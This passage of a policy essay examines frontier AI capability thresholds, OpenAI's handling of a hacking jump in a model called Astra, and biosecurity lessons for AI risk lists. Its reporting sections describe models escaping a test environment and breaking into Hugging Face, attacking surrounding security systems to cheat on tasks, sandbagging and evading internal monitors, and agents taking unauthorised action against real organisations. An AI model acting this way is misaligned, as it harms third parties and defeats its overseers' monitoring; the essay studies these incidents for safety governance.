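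Even so, the gains of April 2026 look like a true jump. They exceeded a stated trend AISI had already revised upwards, and they appeared in two companies' models. Part of the rise in completed network attacks came from a smoother increase in the number of steps models completed, as described earlier, but results on the shorter tasks also exceeded their trend. AISI later called these gains some of the largest it had seen since it began testing.

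Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* suggests that general advances in reasoning and coding may explain why several companies' models improved at about the same time. If so, a model could get better at hacking without being trained for it. A model can also improve between releases. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete the second of AISI's two simulated attacks, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

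It is harder to say whether Astra was another jump. Irregular's results compare it with only one earlier model, and nobody had published a forecast of its scores. OpenAI's account of the expert-led tests gives no result for Sol on the same two targets, so Sol might already have been able to do some of what Astra did there, given enough time and helpers. Astra may also have just continued the faster trend that began in April.

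Whether the capability rose steadily or jumped hardly mattered for OpenAI's preparations, because the company had almost no warning either way. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Sixteen months later, it learned within days that Astra might already have reached that level.

### The jump did not extend to biology

Astra improved far less at predicting the results of biology experiments, which OpenAI uses to look for Critical ability in that field.

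| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: finding flaws in software like OpenAI's own | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | None given |
| Hacking: working out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% | None given |
| Biology: which altered virus shells assemble properly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Biology: how changes affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

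The hacking scores are shares of tasks solved, and the biology scores measure how well the model's predictions matched laboratory results, so the rows are not comparable. But Astra clearly gained much more in hacking than in biological prediction. Morris and colleagues warned that a general score would hide this kind of uneven progress.

Some biology results did improve. According to OpenAI, the non-profit SecureBio recorded its highest score yet on a virology test, and Astra was the first model it had tested that could design workable proteins within the time allowed. OpenAI had also just replaced several of its biology tests, partly because the old ones had flaws. It set provisional thresholds for the new tests with help from a survey of 14 outside experts. It has no long trend on these tests, so a jump would be hard to recognise until it has a few more models to compare.

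Astra also stayed below the High level for speeding up AI research. It solved about 78% of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days, but OpenAI judged that this fell short of its indicator for High.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI's framework told it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its actual response was more complicated.

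| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Began pausing some training after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face; one pause lasted two weeks |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run it had held back |
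| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

On a strict reading, OpenAI did not follow its instruction. It never stopped all development of Astra, and it restarted the large run four days before it confirmed the rating. It also released the model before publishing the promised revision of the framework. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause alone does not show how much the Critical threshold constrains the company.

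The instruction could be read more favourably to OpenAI, as applying only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitoring on 7 August, stopped the work that did not comply, and had more safeguards in place by the time it confirmed the rating. But under that reading, a company can end a halt as soon as it writes standards its own leaders accept. The framework sets no minimum length for the halt and requires no outside approval.

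Still, OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety work.

OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company admitted the restriction would prevent some legitimate security work. OpenAI argued that the abilities would help defenders find serious weaknesses but, without safeguards, could also make attackers more effective.

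OpenAI had evidence that its safeguards had improved. On a set of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. But refusals alone would not be enough to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

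It was harder to show that Astra would not attack anything on its own initiative. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very difficult hacking tasks, along with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable elsewhere. Later in September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to attempt unauthorised attacks on software that other organisations depend on.

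OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which makes such behaviour harder to catch. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI therefore released a model with more dangerous abilities while one of its main protections was becoming less reliable. The company said that these results came mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

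Critics doubted that better security would solve the underlying problem. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that companies have to change their training so that models stop behaving this way, and that nobody knows how. OpenAI agrees that monitoring cannot replace a well-behaved model. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether it is safe to keep releasing stronger models while researchers work on the problem.

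Restricting access also delays the spread of these capabilities for only a limited time. In AISI's tests, leading models that anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stayed the same, a downloadable model would match Astra at hacking between about January and April 2027. It could take longer, because the downloadable models in those tests had matched only closed models from before the April jump.

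### A tracked capability that nobody was monitoring

In July, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

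Hacking was already on the list of capabilities to monitor, so a longer list would not have helped. The gap was that OpenAI had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. According to its statement of 18 August, it had concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest, which were the internal use of its leading models and those models' main training runs.

The framework had a similar gap. For a model at the High level in hacking, it required protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A test of the model's abilities is not a release and may not count as large-scale use. But testers often switch off safeguards to see everything a model can do, as OpenAI did here. OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, it was running the model with the least protection while it was still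 trying to find out how dangerous the model was.

This helps explain why OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's existing rules depended mostly on which level a model had reached and whether the company was about to release it. After July, the company also had to consider what an unfinished model could reach while staff trained and tested it. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in the final, reward-based stage of training or in a test. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the work uses.

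The new rule still begins with an estimate of how capable a model is. If OpenAI wrongly judged another model to be weaker than Sol, it might again leave that model unmonitored. The company reduced this risk by applying its strictest security to all hacking-related work with any model, but a general model can turn out to be unexpectedly good at hacking during a test of something else.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that closely watching agents' records was a basic part of monitoring them. Other organisations had similar trouble. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, says that a Meta model hacked an outside system while Meta was working with an independent testing company. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised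 action against real people and organisations. Organisations that test a dangerous capability more often run the risk of such incidents more often, in addition to using more staff time and computing power.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says that its leaders for hacking, biology and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, different senior staff are responsible for different dangers. These specialists may know their own subjects well, but someone still has to notice activity that doesn't fit neatly into any one of them.

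### How Anthropic and the US government responded

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, but the company still responded to the April jump by restricting access to Mythos and, in June, releasing a safer version called Fable. The blogger Willison notes that Fable is more likely to refuse to turn a software flaw into a working attack. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

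Anthropic held back a powerful hacking model in April without a threshold, whereas OpenAI had one and released its model four weeks after raising the alarm. A company evidently doesn't need a threshold to be cautious, but OpenAI's gave outsiders a written commitment to compare with its behaviour. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Readers could examine that argument but had no earlier commitment to compare it with.

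The US government responded more forcefully to Anthropic's models. The June export controls made the company withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare. Willison suspected that officials had not understood the difference between Mythos and Fable. If he is right, the government removed a version that Anthropic had made safer for public use, along with the more dangerous one.

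In Astra's case, the government mostly received information. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also reported that officials had briefed selected companies that week on the new framework for testing models. The companies still did not know how long a review would take or what counted as a serious enough national risk. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell why one model with hacking capabilities had led to a forced withdrawal and another to a voluntary delay.

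### Should anyone have been watching mathematics?

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

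Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) explains that the result implies two other central conjectures. One, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI. AI systems also found new results in cryptography, the study of how to protect information with codes.

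People who followed mathematics had some warning. By July, an internal OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a flat surface. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark in September, compared with a best score of about 5% in July 2025. That was so close to the maximum that the benchmark could not measure how much further the October model had gone.

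The main argument against tracking mathematics is that a theorem doesn't directly hurt anybody. The most immediate harm has been to mathematicians. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, mostly before the October results. About 70% thought their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. That is a serious loss for them, but it is far below the level of harm that the safety frameworks cover.

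Mathematical progress may also be a poor guide to more dangerous abilities. A computer can check a proof, and AI has generally improved fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Many hacking tasks are also easy to check, because an attack either works or fails. Biology experiments give slower and less certain answers, and Astra's predictions in biology barely improved. A company that treated every mathematical breakthrough as a warning of biological risk would probably waste a lot of its experts' time.

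Encryption is the strongest reason to monitor at least part of mathematics. Banks and armed forces rely on codes that are secure only because nobody knows a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. If an AI system found one, whoever owned the system might keep the method secret and read messages they had recorded years earlier. Organisations would need years to replace the affected codes, and they could not make the old messages private again. A sudden advance would therefore be very dangerous by the tests of reversibility and time to prepare.

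Most results in pure mathematics are a long way from breaking a code. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not in itself break one, since codebreakers could already design methods that assume it is true. But the ability to find mathematical weaknesses in codes could fall between existing categories. The hacking tests that OpenAI lists for Astra cover finding flaws in software and attacking networks, so a model could do badly on all of them and still find a mathematical weakness in a code.

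Better mathematical ability might also help AI companies improve their systems. Pachocki wrote in November that AI could conceivably lead to many rapid advances in the first stage of training as soon as 2027, as it had in mathematics. His prediction comes from someone with a stake in AI research, and better proofs don't automatically lead to better models. But companies already test whether models can automate AI research, because that could make every other danger arrive sooner, and a sudden improvement in original mathematics is a good reason to repeat those tests early.

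On balance, pure mathematics did not need its own threshold or safeguards in 2026. The case for both is much stronger for codebreaking. Cryptographers already test new attacks on deliberately weakened codes, such as ones with shorter keys. Evaluators could use a series of these codes to track a model's progress long before it threatened the codes in use. The company would also have to decide beforehand whom to tell about a successful method, because publishing it could expose everyone who still relied on the code.

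## Which lessons from biosecurity carry over to AI?

The categories that officials use for risky pathogen research carry over most directly to AI models that work on biology, because the feared outcomes are the same. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues took the categories in the May 2024 US policy and asked which abilities an AI model would need to bring about each outcome. They call these "capabilities of concern."

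### From experiments to capabilities

Most of the AI capabilities correspond directly to experiments the policy covers, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explained in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. For experiments that change which species a pathogen can infect, the matching capability is designing such changes. For experiments that weaken immunity, it is designing variants that existing immunity does not recognise. For recreating an extinct virus, it is helping someone through the laboratory work or doing that work without them.

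Grinbaum and Adomaitis had applied similar categories to language models in general, and had to stretch them. They turned a pathogen's host range into the range of people who could misuse a model, and a population's susceptibility into society's reliance on text written by AI. Both are real concerns, but an evaluator could hardly derive a test from either. Pannu and colleagues stayed within biology, so a biologist can at least say what success would look like in each of their categories.

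Checking for success is still difficult. If a model proposes a new genetic sequence, often only a laboratory experiment can show whether it works. When the intended property is dangerous, that experiment could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same skill on something harmless. Evaluators then have to find out how well each proxy predicts the dangerous skill.

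Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test these capabilities without tying the tests to named pathogens. A list of pathogens can't include one that a model has yet to design, and a model that knows a lot about anthrax may not be able to alter a virus. But an evaluator must test the skill on some organism. A model may predict mutations well in a virus that scientists have studied for decades and badly in an obscure one, so a general score depends on which organisms the evaluator chose. Evaluators would need to publish how wide a range of organisms they tested, even if they kept the details secret.

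Testing capabilities one at a time may also miss what they make possible together. The 2024 version of the paper warns that the older categories probably won't capture the risks of combining several AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents that operate specialised biological software, because an agent and the software together may have abilities that neither shows alone. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk on its own, but a greater one if the user can also order DNA or let an agent run the experiments.

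Pannu and colleagues would test first for capabilities that could help start a pandemic, or a similar outbreak among animals or plants, because a toxin or non-contagious germ harms a limited number of people, while a contagious germ can keep spreading even after everyone knows about it. They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on common, smaller accidents. In 2024 they called it infeasible to test for every possible misuse of biology, and in 2025 they softened this to a significant challenge.

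For sudden jumps, the case for starting with pandemics is strong, because an outbreak is irreversible and vaccines take time. One might object that anthrax doesn't spread between people, yet the anthrax letters led Congress to rewrite the law. Pandemics are also the harm whose probability is hardest to estimate, as the disagreement between Righetti and the expert reviewers showed. Other risks still need monitoring, since a company that tested only for pandemic risks could miss a jump in its model's knowledge of poisons.

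### Reviewing a model before anyone trains it

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), proposes checking earlier, by reviewing the risks and benefits of some biological models before they are trained. It cites a survey of more than 1,100 such models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguards against misuse. Many developers publish the weights, after which nobody can add safeguards to the copies.

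The proposal calls for a review if developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. The first condition works because developers usually build these models for a stated purpose, so a reviewer can anticipate a jump in capability from the plan or funding application. EVEScape, for example, was designed to predict which viral mutations would escape immunity.

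The second condition relies on a five-tier classification of biological datasets. Hanke and colleagues prefer it in one respect, because checking what data a model will use takes less judgement than predicting what the model will be able to do. In effect, it is a return to lists, but of datasets instead of organisms. It can't cover every case, because someone can add the data later. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.

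Hanke and colleagues want funders to run the reviews, as they do for laboratory research. The American policy released in July 2026, after their paper, mostly exempts purely computational work, so the government has passed up its most obvious opportunity to require such reviews. Reviews would also be hard to staff, because few people understand all three of AI, biosecurity and national security. If reviews were slow, developers might move to places that don't require them.

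### Testing the comparison

Outside biology, the comparison is much looser. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim argues that it misleads more than it helps. Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences, while AI could do harm through computers, markets, courts or elections. Health agencies have decades of practice with outbreaks and know who should receive reports of them, whereas AI had nothing comparable when Manheim wrote. A reader replied that a comparison is good or bad only for a particular point. Manheim accepts that careful comparisons can be useful. It is sensible to take the main differences one at a time and ask which lessons each affects.

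AI abilities tend to improve together, while pathogens change separately. Altering a flu virus does not make anthrax deadlier, but a model that reasons better may improve at biology and hacking in the same month. Pannu and colleagues expect even their capabilities of concern to be partly correlated, though they say researchers still need to check. Omitting an ability from an AI list is therefore somewhat less dangerous than omitting a pathogen from a pathogen list, because improvement in a listed ability may give warning of improvement in an unlisted one. A jump in one listed ability is also a reason to retest the others, which pathogen regulators rarely need to do. But the correlation is loose. Astra's hacking improved enormously while its biological predictions barely changed.

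Laboratories usually know which organisms they hold, so a government can require them to register. AI developers may not know what their models can do, so a duty to register dangerous abilities would miss any they had not discovered. Hanke and colleagues contrast biological models, whose abilities are mostly intended, with general models, which may become able to help with weapons although nobody set out to teach them to. For general models, the select agent rules are therefore a weaker guide than the long dispute over experiments with unexpected results. The case for judging work by its foreseeable results instead of its intentions, and for testing models instead of asking developers about them, is stronger in AI than in biology.

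AI also changes much faster. The latest revision of the select agent list took 58 months, in which AI time horizons would double 16 times at METR's most recent pace. A procedure with several rounds of public comment cannot work for AI unchanged. But the lesson from missed deadlines matters more for AI, because a delay that did little harm when regulating cattle diseases could make an AI list useless.

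Finally, a few companies hold the strongest models, and they mostly assess these models themselves. American pathogen policy relied on conditions attached to federal grants, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that such conditions don't apply to private AI developers. Regulators would need laws or contracts instead, but they would have far fewer organisations to inspect, at least until others published models of similar ability. The evidence about self-assessment applies more strongly to AI, because a developer who underestimates a model does not risk infection as a virologist does, and may gain a great deal from releasing it.

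### Define dangers by function and by name

In biosecurity, a list of 15 agents left out SARS and MERS, while broader wording left biosafety staff unsure what it covered. Biosecurity therefore needed both descriptions of functions and named agents. Lists of AI capabilities already describe functions, such as helping a novice make a weapon, but they often lack the equivalent of a named agent, something definite enough for two people to check and agree on.

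Some AI rules come close to setting a definite test. The laws in California and New York combine descriptions of harm with a fixed amount of training computation, and the June 2026 federal order calls for a particular benchmark of hacking ability. Google's critical level for cyber attacks is still almost entirely a description of harm. Anterola and colleagues propose acting when a model can complete a specified simulated attack, which would give such a level a definite test.

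A risk threshold needs a published explanation as well as a precise number. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone acquire biological weapons, Anthropic set its threshold for significant risk at a fivefold uplift. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forum post, reports Epoch AI's complaint that it was unclear where such thresholds came from. Biosecurity officials often chose badly, but the CDC published the ratings behind its categories, which let others see how much public fear had influenced them.

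Definite tests could also fill the gap between thresholds. Anthropic concluded that its Mythos and Fable 5 models had reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons but not the higher one, yet it added protections against both dangers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests adding levels in between, based on which practical obstacles a model removes for an attacker. A starting point is the 2024 paper by Pannu and colleagues, which describes how AI might lower obstacles to misusing biology that the National Academies identified in 2018. Evaluators could track each obstacle separately to see which were disappearing.

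The main drawback is the time experts spend writing new tests. A reasonable compromise between openness and secrecy is to publish the skill being tested, the pass mark and the reasons for it, but keep the questions private.

### Keep a route for unforeseen dangers

The best argument for a standing procedure for adding risks to a list is that mirror bacteria were not on any list for three decades after the first warning about them. The European code of practice has such a procedure, because companies are expected to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. OpenAI puts capabilities it is unsure about in a second tier while researchers study them. California and New York would need new legislation to add a risk.

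An AI list needs this route more than a pathogen list does. Manheim points out that AI can do harm in almost any part of society, which is a good reason not to copy pathogen rules but also a reason to expect omissions from the list. The route should be open to people outside the companies, who may be the first to connect a model to a new tool. A cryptographer or power-grid engineer might also recognise a danger in their own field.

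Costs rise quickly if evaluators try to test everything. A model that can use ten specialised tools has 45 possible pairs, plus larger combinations. Officials would also receive poorly founded warnings. They could limit both problems by letting anyone propose an entry but requiring a plausible account of the harm. They could then pay for one or two cheap tests before deciding whether to do more. A proposal would not by itself oblige a company to block users.

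A rough account of harm should be enough, though. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe earlier guidance that asked biologists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen kinds of damage. They think wording like this is one reason the guidance had little lasting effect on science.

### Set dates for review and removal

The select agent reviews overran their two-year deadline, and the government never published criteria for moving an agent out of the top tier. AI rules have started to set dates for review, such as the yearly reviews in OpenAI's governance framework and California's law.

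A yearly review is slow for AI, since time horizons now grow about tenfold in a year. Regulators and companies should still review what belongs on the list every year, but add an earlier review whenever a listed capability or a general measure rises well above its trend. Google's framework allows something similar for its tests but does not require it.

Removal is harder to copy from biosecurity. Modern farming made *Brucella* less of a threat, but an AI capability usually becomes easier to obtain over time. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that although the best model costs more to train each year, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls steeply. A capability that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a good laptop within a couple of years.

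Once anyone can have a capability, restricting the leading companies' models achieves little, yet the danger may be greater than ever. A company should then be able to drop the restriction but keep testing. It could stop testing if better defences had made the harm unlikely, or if years of results had shown that the capability added nothing to what people could already do. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked capabilities in 2025 would have been easier to judge if the company had published such criteria beforehand.

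Reviews take up the time of the same experts who write and run evaluations. They also give companies and politicians a regular chance to delete an inconvenient entry. An entry should therefore stay on the list until someone publishes a decision to remove it, even if reviewers miss a deadline.

### Separate the authors of a list from those it binds

The life scientists who dominated the Fink committee favoured self-regulation. AI companies that publish safety frameworks go further, because each company chooses which dangers to monitor, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own model has crossed them. Even where outsiders wrote the list of dangers, as in Europe and the American states, companies do most of the assessment.

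Outside evaluators help only if they can see enough and say what they found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up. That is a fair concern when faster progress is one of the dangers, but it leaves readers to take much of the argument on trust. METR did keep the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators could ask for the same right, which would burden the company very little.

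Companies can sometimes share more than they do. Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response within two weeks.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that companies often decide what outside testers may examine, and that no company has to act on the results. SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological evaluations. It tests models itself and would probably gain work from such a rule, but the weakness it describes is real.

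Independent review has drawbacks too. Companies know their models best, and outside reviewers need secure access, time and scarce skills. The tuberculosis projects at NIH were suspended when people with authority overruled those with expertise. Hanke and colleagues suggest at least two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymous register of decisions, so that others could check whether reviewers treat similar models alike. Company experts could still give evidence to whoever draws up an AI list, but should not have the final vote on whether an entry stays.

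### Would another field be a better guide?

Nuclear weapons are the most popular alternative to biosecurity as a source of lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on them. The usual objection is that a bomb is one kind of weapon and needs rare material that inspectors can track, whereas AI has many uses and spreads as software. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until an ordinary plot of land contained enough, so that inspectors would have to watch everybody and would still fail.

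Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed handing nuclear technology to an international body. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Rival governments may see a list of forbidden AI capabilities the same way if the leading American companies write it.

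Hatz also mentions aviation as a common comparison. It appeals because it has a numerical safety target, which Koessler and colleagues describe. That approach suits machines whose parts engineers can test in advance and whose failures they can count, so aviation offers AI evaluators a goal more than a method they could use now.

Cybersecurity is the strongest rival to biosecurity as a source of lessons for AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that governments did not respond to the first internet worms by restricting computers. Companies improved their software, paid people to report flaws and installed fixes faster. Automated tools have long found far more flaws than any human could, and defenders adopted them too because anyone could use them. *Lessons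 from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* makes a related argument against fixed lists of known threats. Security specialists once tried to keep attackers out of their networks, but they now assume some will get in, so they check every request.

That record is encouraging for hacking, where a repair can take only days, but much less so for biology, because nobody can update everyone's immune system like software. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments can still block later steps in an attack by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they use AI. But they take time to build, and the people building them need to know which danger is coming first.

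### General measures and resilience instead of a list

Some critics would replace most of the list with a measure of general ability, which doesn't depend on naming each capability. On Anthropic's own index of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above an earlier trend of about 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead, according to figures a commenter quotes in *Over eight months of progress in two*. Opus 4.7 was about one point above the trend, within the normal error. A company watching only this index would have noticed that Mythos was unusual, but not that hacking was the ability to worry about.

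*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the familiar objection that no scale of AI ability has equal steps. The objection applies to specific capabilities too, so it gives no reason to prefer a list of specific capabilities over a general measure. A general measure is most useful where the danger is the pace of progress. Kaplan's stated aim in looking for one is to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight.

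Others would spend less effort on watching AI and more on preparing society. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling AI systems becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that it also blocks good uses. CSET's *AI and Biorisk* warns that focusing on AI alone can draw attention away from existing basic gaps in biosecurity.

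These are good arguments against relying on restrictions, but they don't remove the need for a list of capabilities to monitor. Governments can't prepare for everything at once, and a hospital needs different help against ransomware than against an epidemic. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", and recommends lengthening it by forecasting particular dangers earlier. That requires somebody to choose the dangers and measure them. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend that governments build early warning systems.

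The gap of four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests suggests that the buffer may be short. That could be enough time to repair widely used software, but not to develop a vaccine or replace the equipment in a power grid, so work on those has to begin before a leading model has the capability. Toner also limits the argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is much less confident that preparation would be enough against such machines.
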